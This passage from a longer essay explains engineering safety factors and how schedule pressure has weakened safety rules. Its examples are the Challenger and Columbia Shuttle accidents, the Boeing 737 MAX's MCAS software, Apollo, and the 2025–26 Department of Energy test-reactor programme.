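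Other rules can depend on the old factor without anyone noticing. The boiler code has rules for strengthening the wall around an opening. *Equivalent Safety Evaluation of the 2021 Edition* (Lower, Oland and Rose, 2022) reports that a note in the 2021 code still bases these rules on experience with vessels that had factors of 4 and 5. Lower and colleagues calculate that the current limits still leave a factor of at least 1.5 against collapse, but engineers who lower one factor have to look for other rules that relied on it.

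New evidence has also made the code stricter. According to the history that Oland and colleagues reprint, new data at times led the committees to significantly lower the allowed stress at high temperatures.

### What the extra strength can absorb

A safety margin helps most with what the designer did not account for. On the Space Shuttle's first flight, the pressure wave from booster ignition had a higher frequency than engineers expected and matched a natural vibration of the vehicle. The Shuttle landed safely, though an inspector later found a buckled strut. In 1985 a China Airlines Boeing 747 fell 30,000 feet in under two and a half minutes, and the people on board felt up to 5 g, five times normal gravity. Designers typically plan for 2.5 g in a large airliner, so the safety factor of 1.5 covered only 3.75 g, but the aircraft survived. A load can still exceed the margin, as it did in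 1966 when a BOAC Boeing 707 met a gust well beyond its design limit near Mount Fuji and broke up.

Owners also change how they use a structure. NASA expected the International Space Station to spend more than 15 years in orbit, under loads that nobody could foresee during design. NASA therefore told engineers to calculate with slightly more cautious wall thicknesses than it later required for the Orion capsule, whose missions were easier to define.

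Engineers disagree about whether the factor should also cover bad workmanship and mistakes. Hansson says one of its purposes is to protect against human error. Zipay and colleagues say the aircraft factor covers excess loads, the bending they cause, and parts that are slightly thin but within tolerance. They say it is not meant to cover faulty analysis, poor design, variable materials or misdrilled holes, and protects against these only by luck.

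Hansson is right about the physics, since the extra metal resists a load whatever caused the problem. But Zipay and colleagues have the better rule for managers, because nobody can use the same margin twice. For example, a part with a safety factor of 1.5 might lose 20 per cent of its strength to a bad weld, which leaves a factor of 1.2, and then 10 per cent of the rest to corrosion, which leaves 1.08. The part can still carry its expected load, and each inspector may reasonably say that the factor covers the defect. If a storm then raises the load by 20 per cent, the factor falls to 0.9 and the part breaks.

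An inspector who accepts a bad weld because of the safety factor should subtract the lost strength from the margin and record what remains. Some margin must still be left for the unknown. Muller and Schmid, who worked on structural criteria for the US Air Force, expected designers to use more reliability calculations but thought designers would still need some safety factor because it covered many contingencies.

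### When more strength does not help

A safety factor protects only against the kind of failure engineers calculated it for. ASME lists eight ways a pressure vessel can fail, including buckling, corrosion and metal fatigue, which is cracking under repeated loads. Limiting stress does not by itself prevent buckling, which also depends on the vessel's shape and stiffness. The ordinary rules for boilers and pressure vessels do not cover fatigue. Lower and colleagues note that too much reinforcement around an opening can shorten fatigue life.

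Making a steel plate thicker may not prevent brittle fracture, because cold steel of poor toughness can split from a small flaw at a stress far below its measured strength. In January 1943 the new tanker *Schenectady* cracked almost in two while moored in calm water in Oregon. ASME's code deals with brittle fracture through the choice of material rather than stress analysis.

A large factor can also become an excuse not to test. Early in the Shuttle programme, Air Force payloads that had already passed strength tests needed modifications. NASA agreed that engineers could approve the modifications by calculation if they showed a factor of 2. According to Zipay and colleagues, designers then came to treat that factor as general permission to leave structures untested. This is tempting when a project is late, since adding metal to a drawing is quicker than building a test rig. But the calculation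 that gives a factor of 2 may contain the mistake that a test would reveal. If an engineer overlooks half of the load, the true factor is 1. NASA's later Constellation programme stated that no factor removes the need for testing and that engineers must decide each case separately.

Air Force engineers originally proposed the spacecraft factor of 1.4 for a single booster, together with a factor of 1.1 against permanent stretching. NASA projects kept the 1.4 but commonly dropped the 1.1. A working group of structural engineers later judged 1.4 a suitable minimum for metal structures on crewed and uncrewed flights, and put it into the standard that is now NASA's *Structural Design and Test Factors of Safety for Spaceflight Hardware* (2022).

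Even a correct safety factor gives little warning or protection if a small change in conditions can cause a sudden, complete failure, as it often can in software.

### "A safety factor of three"

Hot gas had eroded the rubber seals in the Shuttle's boosters on several flights before the *Challenger* accident. On one flight, the erosion reached a third of the way to the centre of the seal's round cross-section. In an experiment, engineers had found that a seal failed only when cut all the way to the centre. In the review before *Challenger*'s last launch, officials compared the two depths and claimed a safety factor of three.

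Feynman's *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* uses the example of a bridge to explain safety factors. Engineers may design a bridge to withstand three times its expected load, in case the load is heavier than they think or the material has flaws. If the expected load then cracks a beam a third of the way through, the design has failed. The bridge had no safety factor, even though it is still standing.

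The seals were not supposed to erode at all, so erosion was evidence that the design was wrong. The officials instead treated the part of the seal that remained as spare strength. A genuine safety factor compares a part's strength with a load that the designer expected and understood. The officials compared the damage that would destroy a seal with the damage on one flight, without knowing what had caused that damage or why it varied from joint to joint. Nothing they knew ruled out erosion three times as deep on the next flight.

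They also had a mathematical model of the erosion, but it was a curve fitted to data on a similar material. Some measurements were twice as high as the curve and others half as high. That uncertainty alone made erosion of twice the predicted depth quite possible, which would use up most of a safety factor of three. The gas jet was unpredictable too, because its strength depended on holes in the putty that shielded the seals. Gas had also leaked past some seals, which suggested that a seal could fail without eroding all the way through.

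Feynman found similar reasoning about the Shuttle's main engines. The original rule required two sample engines to run without failure for twice as long as NASA would allow an engine to operate. NASA later applied the rule to parts such as the fuel pump, whose turbine blades sometimes cracked. Inspectors found the earliest crack after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power, and NASA then made 1,375 seconds the limit for the blades. The answer to the objection that this abandoned the factor of 2 was that one turbine had run for 3,800 seconds without cracks, and half of that was 1,900, so the new limit was cautious.

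Two other turbines that had run at least as long had 17 cracked blades between them. The crack found at 1,375 seconds had started at some unknown time after the previous inspection, at 1,100 seconds. Half of that last crack-free time would have given a limit of 550 seconds.

NASA's remaining argument was that a cracked blade did not count as a failure unless it broke completely, although the FAA did count cracks. By this definition, no engine had yet failed. Feynman accepted that cracks might grow slowly enough for inspectors to find them before a blade broke, but he asked how well anyone knew this when the evidence was three engines that had run for about 3,000 seconds with a few cracked blades.

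## How schedule pressure weakens the rules

NASA kept its rule on test-running Shuttle engines, but the rule no longer constrained anyone once NASA had decided that a cracked blade was not a failure. Schedule pressure, the push to skip, shorten or reinterpret safety work to meet a date, often weakens rules in the same way, without changing their wording.

### Four ways round a rule

- Managers grant a waiver for one flight, then grant it again for the next. When the Shuttle *Columbia* was lost in 2003, NASA was tracking 5,396 critical items on the Shuttle, and 3,222 of them had waivers, according to Leveson and Cutcher-Gershenfeld, in *What System Safety Engineering Can Learn from the Columbia Accident*. More than a third of those waivers had gone ten years without a review.
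- Analysts move a hazard into a milder class. The strict rule still covers everything in the strict class, but this hazard is no longer there.
- Managers cut tests and inspections. In *Beyond the Widget* (2004), a member of the board that investigated the *Columbia* accident writes that government inspections fell from more than 40,000 per launch to just over 8,000. The cut came with a move to contractors, and he thinks 8,000 could have been enough if NASA had managed them properly.
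- Managers reverse the burden of proof. Engineers normally have to show that a launch is safe. If they have to show that it is unsafe, any gap in the data becomes a reason to launch.

One of these changes can make another easier. In 1981 NASA set up a panel to review Shuttle hazards, with a chair and members from its safety organisations. Leveson and Cutcher-Gershenfeld describe how the Shuttle programme first sent advisers to the panel, then members, until by 2000 it supplied the chair and its members outnumbered the safety engineers. The panel also came to review only problems that NASA labelled "out of family", meaning outside its previous experience. Labelling a problem "in family" therefore also removed it from the panel's agenda.

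### Drift and precedent

The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen offered a general explanation in *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997). He described work as moving within three boundaries. The organisation goes bankrupt if work crosses the first, staff are overloaded if it crosses the second, and an accident happens if it crosses the third. Managers push work away from bankruptcy, and staff look for easier ways to do it. Both pressures tend to move it towards the accident boundary, which is the hardest of the three to see.

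Several layers of protection make that boundary even harder to see, because someone can disable one layer without any visible effect while the others hold. On the compressed-air tank, the technician who wires in a battery sees only that the tank no longer empties during tests. Rasmussen thought the Zeebrugge capsize and the Bhopal and Chernobyl disasters all followed a long drift of this kind. His model predicts faster drift under greater cost or deadline pressure. It also predicts that retraining the person who took the last step will not prevent the next accident, because the same pressures will act on that person's successor. He recommended making the boundary visible and teaching people to cope near it.

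In *NASA Cultures*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan puts more weight on precedent. She uses "normalization of deviance" to describe how people gradually come to accept a result that their own design forbids. Engineers analyse an unexpected fault and calculate that the design could tolerate somewhat more. The next decision starts from that precedent.

Vaughan explains why the warnings did not stop this process at NASA. Some were mixed, because a flight with damage would be followed by one with little or none, and engineers believed they had fixed the problem. Others seemed weak because the circumstances looked unlikely to recur. Eventually damage was so common that it seemed normal. Senior managers relied on project teams for information, so they heard the teams' reassuring conclusion without the doubts behind it.

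Vaughan includes deadlines and budgets as part of what she calls a culture of production. But her model predicts that people will mostly follow procedure and feel they have done everything required. It also predicts that a hazard classified as mild will keep that classification after the deadline passes or the managers change, whereas Rasmussen's model predicts that the drift will slow once the pressure eases.

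### Challenger's seals

Under a 1977 Shuttle requirement, most subsystems had to survive one failure and still let the crew end the mission safely. NASA called this "fail-safe", although it is a rule about redundancy. The two rubber seals in each booster joint were supposed to satisfy it.

In the same year, engineers pressurised a booster case with water and found that the joint opened by up to 0.052 inches, although the design analysis had predicted that it would close. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, objected in memos in 1978 and 1979. In the second memo, they called the contractor's position "completely unacceptable". The Commission found no reply. In November 1980 NASA nevertheless listed the joint as Criticality 1R, the class for dangerous parts that have a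 backup. NASA acknowledged in the same entry that nobody could verify that the backup seal would work once the pressure passed about 40 per cent of its expected maximum.

After more tests, Marshall accepted that the second seal might not work, and on 17 December 1982 it reclassified the joint as Criticality 1, meaning it had no backup. The joint now plainly broke the 1977 requirement. On 28 March 1983, less than a week before the sixth Shuttle flight, NASA waived the requirement. Two NASA officials told the Commission that the waiver was meant to let that flight go ahead. Michael Weeks, who signed it, denied any connection and said that people in the programme had considered the boosters one of their least worrying components.

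Even after the joint moved to the stricter class, managers at Marshall still believed that the second seal would work except when the parts fit together badly, and some documents listed the joint as 1R long afterwards. This may be why the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) describes NASA as demoting the joint from 1 to 1R. The earlier Commission's dates show the opposite change, from 1R to 1, and that Commission had studied the seals in more detail. So on *Challenger*, NASA made the class stricter and used a waiver to avoid the consequences.

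Hot gas first eroded a booster seal in flight in November 1981, but the top-level reviewers who cleared the next flight did not hear of it. When erosion returned in February 1984, Morton Thiokol, the booster manufacturer, calculated that the gas could remove at most 0.090 inches of rubber. In a laboratory test, a seal had held with 0.095 inches missing. NASA concluded from this 0.005-inch margin that erosion was no reason to stop flying. In April 1984, NASA headquarters asked for a formal review of the booster joints. It received the final answer in August 1985, after nine more Shuttle flights.

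In July 1985, after engineers found that gas had eroded a second seal, Marshall imposed a launch constraint, a formal bar on flying until someone resolves the problem. The booster project manager then repeatedly waived it, including for *Challenger*'s last launch.

NASA was trying to fly much more often during these years. It had planned for 24 flights a year by 1990 and managed nine in 1985. The Commission found that the rising flight rate had shortened training, left crews short of spare parts and drawn staff towards whatever was most urgent. Vaughan adds that NASA reduced its safety workforce at the same time. However, part of the increase in seal damage had a technical cause. Engineers checked each joint by forcing air between the seals, and they had raised the pressure from 50 pounds per square inch on the early flights to 200. The air probably blew holes in the protective putty. Before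 the change, one of the first nine flights had a damaged seal in a joint between booster segments, compared with more than half of the flights afterwards.

In January 1985 a Shuttle flew after three unusually cold nights on the launch pad, and gas got past one seal and reached the second. Engineers realised they needed data on how the seals behaved in the cold, but the work had low priority because such weather seemed unlikely to return to Florida. It returned a year later, and on the evening before *Challenger*'s launch, engineers at Thiokol, NASA's contractor, recommended waiting for warmer weather. In a telephone conference of 34 people in three places, those in charge wanted numbers that the engineers did not have because nobody had done the tests. The Commission concluded that NASA had made Thiokol prove the launch unsafe.

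### Columbia and 19 February 2004

NASA originally required the Shuttle's external fuel tank to shed no debris. It therefore required the heat-resistant tiles on the orbiter, which carried the crew, to withstand only impacts of less than 0.006 foot-pounds, roughly the energy of a one-gram paper clip that falls 80 centimetres. On the first flight, in 1981, debris damaged so many tiles that workers had to replace more than 300.

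The largest pieces of insulating foam came from a ramp near the front of the tank. When foam broke off, NASA usually recorded an in-flight anomaly, which someone had to resolve or show to be harmless before the next launch.

| Foam loss from the ramp | NASA's response |
|---|---|
| June 1983 | Recorded an anomaly and closed it after repairing the tiles |
| January 1990 | Recorded an anomaly and closed it after making small vent holes in the foam |
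| June 1992 | Closed one anomaly as an "accepted flight risk" and another as not a safety issue |
| October 2002 | Recorded no anomaly and asked for a report, due after the next launch |

The 1983 repairs fixed the damage but not its cause. In 1992, one NASA office closed a foam loss as an "accepted risk", meaning a danger that managers choose to tolerate, while another closed the same event under a label that meant there was no danger. Two more foam losses, in 1992 and 1994, went unnoticed until the Columbia Accident Investigation Board had NASA review its films.

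In mid-2001 NASA promised the White House and Congress that it would complete the American core of the International Space Station, and it planned to launch the last piece, a module called Node 2, on 19 February 2004. The Board found that everyone considered the date realistic at first. Technical problems then grounded the Shuttles in the summer of 2002, but NASA kept the date. By October 2002, it would have had to launch ten flights in less than 16 months to meet it. Headquarters sent managers a screen saver that counted down to the day, and typically more than half of the slides in the monthly briefings to NASA's Administrator were about how much time remained.

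NASA was taking extra risks to meet a date that it expected to miss. Managers looked for days they could save, and their charts list reduced structural inspections, less testing of the station module, and work over the holidays. Seven flight controllers on *Columbia*'s last mission lacked current certificates. In December 2002 the managers estimated a date for Node 2 between 19 March and 19 April 2004, one to two months after the 19 February target on the same slide.

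Foam lost in October 2002 gouged the insulation on one of the boosters. A photographic team recommended recording the loss as an anomaly. Managers instead assigned an "action" to find the cause by 5 December, even though the next Shuttle was due to fly on 10 November. They later postponed the deadline until after *Columbia*'s flight. A long delay would have kept the station's crew in orbit beyond an agreed limit of 180 days and made NASA miss the Node 2 date.

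At the review for the November flight, the manager responsible for the tank argued that foam had never caused dangerous damage and wrongly claimed that the ramp's design had not changed. NASA's safety office put the chance of no further loss at 99 per cent. It got this figure by including the ramp on the other side, which had never been seen to lose foam, and leaving out the three earlier losses it knew about. The Board counted seven losses in the 72 flights with usable pictures, or about one in ten, and called the safety office's calculation a "sleight-of-hand effort".

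*Columbia* took off on 16 January 2003, and foam from the same ramp hit its left wing 82 seconds later. Engineers asked for satellite pictures of the wing. According to Vaughan, getting them would have meant turning the orbiter, which would have lengthened the mission and probably delayed a later launch. Managers again asked the engineers to prove there was a danger, this time without the pictures that might have proved it. Linda Ham, who chaired the team managing the flight, reread November's argument for flying with foam loss and wrote that it "was lousy then and still is". The Board found that most of her questions about the foam concerned its effect on the next launch. *Columbia* broke up during its return on 1 February, killing its crew of seven.

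### One sensor on the 737 MAX

Boeing launched the 737 MAX in August 2011 to compete with the more efficient Airbus A320neo. Boeing promised airlines that pilots of earlier 737s would not need simulator training to fly it. The MAX had larger engines, mounted further forward, which changed how it handled when its nose was high, so Boeing added software called MCAS that pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal tail.

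MCAS originally activated only in rare high-speed manoeuvres. It needed two signals, one for the angle of the wing to the airflow and one for the force of the turn, and it could move the tail by 0.6 degrees. In 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds, removed the need for the force signal, and let it move the tail by up to 2.5 degrees at a time.

Boeing had classed an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", and it kept that class after the change. Under the FAA's scale, a major failure may happen up to once in 100,000 flight hours. The ban on relying on a single part covers only catastrophic failures, so MCAS could take its reading from one sensor. If 400 aircraft each flew 3,000 hours a year, the limit would allow twelve unwanted activations a year, which would be tolerable only if pilots could handle every one.

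Boeing assumed that pilots could handle an unwanted activation of MCAS, the 737 MAX's automated flight-control software. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that Boeing had tested such an activation in a simulator without simulating the failed sensor that might cause it, so the pilots did not face the other alarms that a bad sensor would set off. *The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX*, a 2020 report by the majority staff of the House transportation committee, describes an earlier simulator session in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond and called the result catastrophic. In a 2015 email, a Boeing engineer asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor.

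On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air MAX took off from Jakarta with a sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down more than twenty times before the aircraft hit the sea, killing 189 people. Indonesian investigators listed the reliance on one sensor and the assumptions about pilots among the causes. After the crash, the FAA estimated that, without a fix, the MAX might have about 15 fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. It sent pilots instructions and let the aircraft fly while Boeing rewrote the software.

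An Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed on 10 March 2019 after another false reading, killing 157 people. China grounded the type the next day. On 12 March the FAA said it had found "no basis to order grounding the aircraft", but it grounded the MAX a day later. China treated two similar crashes as enough reason to stop flights until the crashes were explained, while the FAA waited for proof of a common cause.

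The House staff listed production pressure first among their findings and noted that Boeing had kept a countdown clock in a conference room. Rasmussen's model fits this case better than Vaughan's, because the MAX had been in service for only 17 months before the first crash and no one had a long series of anomalies to get used to. Boeing wrongly predicted how pilots would respond. A higher hazard class would have taken more time and might have forced Boeing to break its promise about training, but the record does not show that Boeing chose the class for that reason.

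### Experiments on hurried programmers

Accidents are too rare and too varied for anyone to measure how deadlines affect them, but software researchers can at least give similar people the same task with different time limits.

*Time Pressure in Software Engineering* (2020), by Kuutila, Mäntylä and colleagues, reviews 102 papers selected from 5,414 sources. Most of the high-quality studies found that people under time pressure produced more per hour but did lower-quality work. The effects appeared most often in quality assurance, which includes testing. The review also found conflicting results and could not establish in general when pressure helps and when it harms.

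*Time Pressure* (Mäntylä, Petersen and colleagues, 2014), one of the better experiments, found no statistically significant fall in how much people accomplished in total when they were hurried. Its 54 participants reviewed software requirements and wrote test cases, some with ample time and some in a hurry, yielding 97 observations. Hurried participants wrote tests much faster, by about 1.3 standard deviations, and reviewed requirements moderately faster, by 0.65. The paper recommends moderate pressure, for short periods, on simple and well-structured tasks. However, an experiment of this size could easily miss a small loss of quality, which matters when the target is one failure in a billion hours.

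Salman, Turhan and Vegas (2019) studied whether time pressure makes testers favor tests that confirm a program does what it should over tests that try to make it go wrong. They gave 42 graduate students a specification and counted how many tests of each kind they wrote. The students wrote far more confirming tests even without a deadline, and the preference was no stronger among those with less time.

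These experiments provide some evidence that haste makes testing worse, but the participants worked for only a few hours and had nothing at stake. None of them could grant a waiver, lower a severity class or ask a colleague to prove that a launch was unsafe. The 737 MAX and Shuttle decisions took place over months or years, in organisations where a delay would have embarrassed people.

### Did pressure cause the accidents?

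Investigators look closely at projects that failed, and nearly every large project has a deadline. Suppose 80 of 100 projects run under heavy pressure, and five end in disaster for reasons unrelated to it. On average, four of those five will have been under pressure. Investigators would find anxious emails and lost test days in those four, and could reasonably but wrongly blame the schedule without having read the emails of the 76 hurried projects that went well.

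Leveson and Cutcher-Gershenfeld point out that the fatal problem is much easier to recognise in hindsight. They note that foam was one of thousands of problems with waivers, and that NASA had tried several fixes.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board asked whether there had been undue pressure to meet the launch date for Node 2, a section of the International Space Station. Senior managers said no and the workforce said yes, and the Board judged that the evidence favoured the workforce. It concluded that NASA's commitment to the date had influenced many decisions in the months before *Columbia*'s launch. It wrote only that the pressure may have had a subtle influence on how the foam strikes were handled. The Board listed schedule pressure among the organisational causes of the accident, alongside tight budgets, changing priorities, poor communication and a habit of treating past success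 as evidence of safety.

Schedule pressure did not always weaken NASA's rules in 2002. That summer, when the schedule already had very little slack, engineers found cracks in the metal liners of fuel lines. NASA grounded every Shuttle until it had dealt with them, and the Board thought it handled the problem well. A few months later, under the same deadline, NASA kept flying despite foam loss. The cracks were in the class of problems that could destroy a Shuttle, whereas NASA had been treating foam loss as a repair job for at least a decade, since long before anyone chose a date for Node 2. This supports Vaughan's emphasis on precedent and suggests how precedent and schedule pressure combine: a deadline does the most harm when an organisation has already decided that a problem is minor, because nobody will delay the schedule to fix it.

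Investigators also disagree about how much the managers knew. Vaughan argues that NASA kept flying because each decision made sense to the people who made it, given the precedents and information they had, and not because of negligence or complacency. The Board similarly wrote that Feynman's comparison with Russian roulette works only in hindsight, since a player knows that the gun may be loaded. The earlier presidential commission was harsher. According to *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, the commission found that managers there and at Thiokol knew or should have known that the joints were hazardous, and that the accident was predictable.

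The record partly supports both sides. The official who signed the 1983 waiver apparently believed the boosters were safe, and NASA's engineers recorded their erosion calculations openly. Yet the waiver stated that there was no reliable backup, and Ham's email shows that a manager could sit through a meeting where a bad argument was accepted and recognise afterwards that it was bad. There was also some plain deception at Boeing, which admitted in 2021 that two of its technical pilots had misled the FAA about MCAS. That admission concerned pilot training, not the severity class, and a jury later acquitted one of the pilots.

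The *Columbia* inquiry is not an independent test of Vaughan's theory. She developed it in a book about *Challenger*, then joined the Board's staff and largely wrote the chapter of its report that compares the two accidents. The parallels she found are real, but someone with a different theory might have picked out others.

A better test would include decisions that did not end in disaster. The Shuttle flew 113 times up to *Columbia*'s loss, and NASA reviewed anomalies after each flight. Researchers could take several hundred of these, remove the dates and outcomes, and ask engineers to rate how serious each one was from the technical evidence alone. They could then compare the ratings with how NASA classed each anomaly and how many spare days the schedule had that week. If pressure matters, NASA should have classed equally serious anomalies as milder when there was less time. A simpler check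 would be whether NASA granted more waivers in the last week before a launch than ordinary administrative reasons would explain.

Neither comparison would show whether a later date would have saved a particular crew. To find that out, researchers would need to compare projects with similar technology and different deadlines, including hurried ones that succeeded and unhurried ones that failed. For the 737 MAX, they could count how often each maker, across many airliner programmes, had to raise a severity class after the aircraft entered service. If makers without a close rival had to do so just as often, competition would not explain the single sensor well.

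## Meeting a fixed date: Apollo and the 2026 test reactors

Two hurried American programmes met deadlines set by presidents. In May 1961 John F. Kennedy told Congress that the country should land a man on the Moon and bring him home before the decade ended. The Apollo programme did so in July 1969 with Apollo 11, despite an earlier fire that killed three astronauts. In May 2025 Donald Trump asked for three new test reactors to reach criticality, a self-sustaining chain reaction, by 4 July 2026. Four met the deadline, in tests much less dangerous than running a power plant.

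### Build it simply, then double it

George Low took charge of the Apollo spacecraft in 1967. In NASA's *What Made Apollo a Success?* (1971), a collection of articles by people who ran the programme, he says Apollo's main design rule was to build things simply and then double many of the parts.

The spacecraft's main engine had to fire behind the Moon, out of radio contact, to bring the crew home. It burned two liquids that ignite when they meet, so it needed no ignition system. The lining of its combustion chamber charred away slowly, so it needed no coolant pipes. Apollo's designers combined valves in series and in parallel where a single failure could have killed the crew. Two valves in series still stop the flow if one sticks open, and two in parallel still let it through if one sticks shut.

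Low also wanted few connections between large pieces of hardware. About 100 wires joined the Saturn rocket to the spacecraft, few enough for one person to understand them all and work out what a change on either side would do.

His other rule was to control changes strictly. A design that has passed its tests should not need to change, and any change may invalidate the test results. Low chaired a board of senior engineers, an astronaut and the contractors' managers that met weekly and had to approve each change. By his later count, the board considered 1,697 changes between June 1967 and July 1969 and approved 1,341, rejecting about one in five.

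The Apollo 13 accident in April 1970 exposed weaknesses in both redundancy and the control of changes. Low's article, first published in a journal a month earlier, had cited as an example of redundancy the three fuel cells that supplied electricity, any one of which could bring the spacecraft home. When an oxygen tank exploded and damaged the only other one, all three fuel cells stopped for lack of oxygen. The crew survived by using the lunar module, a separate craft with its own batteries and oxygen. The tank failed partly because of an uncontrolled change made years earlier. Engineers had raised the voltage for its heaters at the launch site from 28 to 65 volts, but nobody changed the heaters' safety switches to match.

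### The fire of January 1967

On 27 January 1967, Gus Grissom, Ed White and Roger Chaffee were rehearsing a countdown inside their spacecraft, on top of an unfuelled rocket, when a fire broke out. They were due to fly the spacecraft in February. The cabin burst about 15 seconds after the first report of the fire, and all three died.

The cabin held pure oxygen because of the simplicity rule. In space, oxygen at about a third of normal air pressure is enough to breathe, and a one-gas system is lighter and has fewer parts to fail than one that mixes two gases. On the ground, however, crews filled the cabin with oxygen at slightly more than normal air pressure to check for leaks. Materials that are hard to light in air burn fiercely in those conditions, and the cabin contained a lot of nylon netting and Velcro. The earlier Mercury and Gemini spacecraft had used pure oxygen without a fire.

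The hatch was also safe in space, because it opened inwards and the cabin pressure held it shut. The fire quickly raised that pressure, and on a door of half a square metre, each extra pound per square inch adds a force equal to the weight of about 350 kilograms. Even in ideal conditions, the crew needed at least 90 seconds to get out.

NASA's review board never found the exact source of ignition, though it suspected an electrical arc in damaged or badly protected wiring. It found that NASA had not classed the test as hazardous, because the rocket held no fuel, so emergency crews and equipment were not ready for a cabin fire. As with the Shuttle's foam, strict precautions existed but did not apply, because someone had classed the hazard as mild. The board also found that the manufacturer had delivered the spacecraft with 113 significant engineering changes still to make, and had issued 623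 more after delivery. This is the background to Low's change board, which began work that June.

Engineers then redesigned the spacecraft. They replaced the old hatch with a single one that opened outwards within seconds. They removed or shielded most of the flammable material, protected the wiring, and set fire to full-size mock-ups to see whether flames would spread. On the launch pad the cabin now held 60 per cent oxygen and 40 per cent nitrogen, and the crew's system gradually replaced the mixture with oxygen after lift-off. Changing the gas mixture made a simple design somewhat more complex, but it was clearly worth it.

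### Where Apollo found the time

After the fire, no American astronaut flew for more than 20 months, until Apollo 7 carried a crew in October 1968. The pause delayed the program less than its length suggests, because neither the Saturn V Moon rocket nor the lunar module was ready in early 1967. Engineers kept working on both while others rebuilt the cabin, and NASA made three flights without crews.

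NASA also reduced the number of flights it needed. The spacecraft that burned was an early version that could not dock with a lunar module, and NASA gave up flying crews in that version. Years before the fire, it had decided to test the Saturn V with all its stages live on the first flight instead of adding one stage at a time, which removed several launches from the plan.

Money also mattered. NASA's share of federal spending peaked at more than 4 per cent in 1966, and about 400,000 people worked on Apollo. Most of that spending came before the fire, so the programme already had factories, test stands and trained staff when it had to recover.

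NASA's boldest move to save time came in 1968. The lunar module was late, so Low proposed sending Apollo 8 around the Moon that December without one. On the Saturn V's last test flight, in April, two second-stage engines had stopped early and the third stage had failed to restart. NASA found the causes, tested its repairs on the ground and put a crew on the next rocket. The flight succeeded and gave the programme practice in navigating to the Moon months earlier than planned. But the crew had no lunar module to retreat to, so an explosion like Apollo 13's would have killed them.

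Apollo therefore met its date partly through good engineering and partly by accepting risks that happened to turn out well. Seven attempted landings are too few to determine how much luck contributed.

### An order with a date in it

Executive Order 14301, which Trump signed on 23 May 2025, told the energy secretary to approve at least three reactors "with the goal of achieving criticality in each" by the 250th anniversary of American independence. It moved oversight of these commercial test reactors to the Department of Energy from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which normally regulates commercial reactors. Congress set up the NRC in 1975 to replace an agency that had both promoted and regulated nuclear power. In Michigan Public's *Trump's rush to build nuclear reactors across the U.S. raises safety worries*, former NRC chair Allison Macfarlane calls that dual role a very strong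 conflict of interest.

Companies in the new programme had to pay for building, running and dismantling their reactors, according to Nuclear News' *DOE opens pilot program to authorize test reactors outside national labs* (2025). In return, they needed no NRC licence for the tests, the Department of Energy assigned each company a team to help, and the NRC would fast-track approved designs later. The department chose 11 projects from 10 companies in August 2025.

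One was a test version of a reactor from the company Oklo. The NRC had rejected Oklo's application in 2022 because of "significant information gaps" about possible accidents and the classification of safety systems. Oklo told Michigan Public that it had continued its safety analysis throughout. Energy Secretary Chris Wright sat on Oklo's board until he took office.

At a June 2025 meeting with the companies, department lawyer Seth Cohen promised that safety officials would not let the government keep anyone from going critical by the date, according to Michigan Public. A sponsor can make such a promise meaning only to prevent needless delay, but an official who finds a real gap in a safety analysis three weeks before the deadline also has to stop a company from going critical. The Breakthrough Institute, which supports nuclear power, warned in *Making DOE's Nuclear Reactor Pilot Program Work*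 that the timetable put extraordinary pressure on the licensing office to approve the reactors.

### What the department cut

The department rewrote its internal orders, which set the requirements for reactors under its authority, and shared them with the companies but not the public. NPR's *Secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules are made public* (2026) found that the department had cut 750 pages, about two-thirds of the total. The cuts included hundreds of pages on training guards and securing nuclear material, and the new orders loosened groundwater protections.

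A page count does not show whether the design rules changed. Most of those rules are in one order, the Department of Energy's *Facility Safety* (2025), which for these reactors replaces the department's *Facility Safety* (2012), last amended in 2019.

| Requirement | Earlier order | Order for the new reactors |
|---|---|---|
| Single failures | Active systems in the highest safety class must meet the single-failure criterion | Unchanged |
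| Failure modes | The most probable failures must make a safe condition more likely | Unchanged |
| Margins and barriers | Conservative design margins and several physical barriers | Unchanged |
| Industry codes that apply to the design | Contractors "must" satisfy them | Contractors "should" satisfy them |
| Exemptions | A Central Technical Authority must agree; allow 45 days for advice from the nuclear safety office | The Office of Nuclear Energy's own approval authority decides within 14 days |
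| Care of safety systems | A qualified engineer for each active system in the programme | Programme removed |
| Workers' radiation dose | Within the limits and as low as reasonably achievable | Within the limits |
| Sprinklers in new buildings | Above 5,000 square feet, or where a fire could cost more than $5.9 million | Where safety documents, a fire analysis or danger to life or the mission call for them |

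The new order keeps the rules on safe failure, redundancy and strength, mostly word for word, and adds a line listing ASME's boiler code for reactor vessels. It still requires that nothing in the surroundings, such as heat or radiation, be able to disable the most important safety equipment through a common cause.

The wording that makes codes binding is less clear than before. The contractors' general requirements now say "should" instead of "must", but other passages still require contractors to follow any code identified as applicable unless they obtain relief. Similarly, Section 6 now says designers "should" apply the standard for the single-failure criterion, but a later attachment says they "must" apply it unless the department approves another. A contractor in a hurry and an inspector could therefore cite conflicting passages.

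The larger changes affect who checks the work. The earlier order assigned the department's Office of Enterprise Assessments to review compliance independently, but the new list of responsibilities leaves that office out. The system engineers, also missing from the new order, were responsible for tracking the condition of a safety system and agreeing to changes in its design, much as Low's board did for Apollo. An exemption is a kind of waiver, like the one that let *Challenger* fly without a reliable backup seal, so an order that keeps a rule but speeds up exemptions from it deserves more suspicion than the rule's unchanged wording suggests.

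This does not show that anyone misused the quicker route. A 14-day limit could simply keep requests from waiting unattended, and the 14 days start only when a request is substantially complete.

According to NPR, the department says the orders speed up review "while maintaining safety and security standards". It described the early copies as part of a revision process, though NPR notes that they were marked "Approved", with nothing to show they were drafts. Edwin Lyman, who directs nuclear power safety at the Union of Concerned Scientists, objects that the department was slashing the procedures that normally ensure a reactor is safe and secure.

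The department's argument is stronger on design, since its engineers still had to meet the main rules. Lyman is right about procedure, because the cuts removed people who could have objected and who worked outside the office responsible for the date. Neither side can yet point to a reactor that the cuts made safer or more dangerous.

### Five reactors go critical

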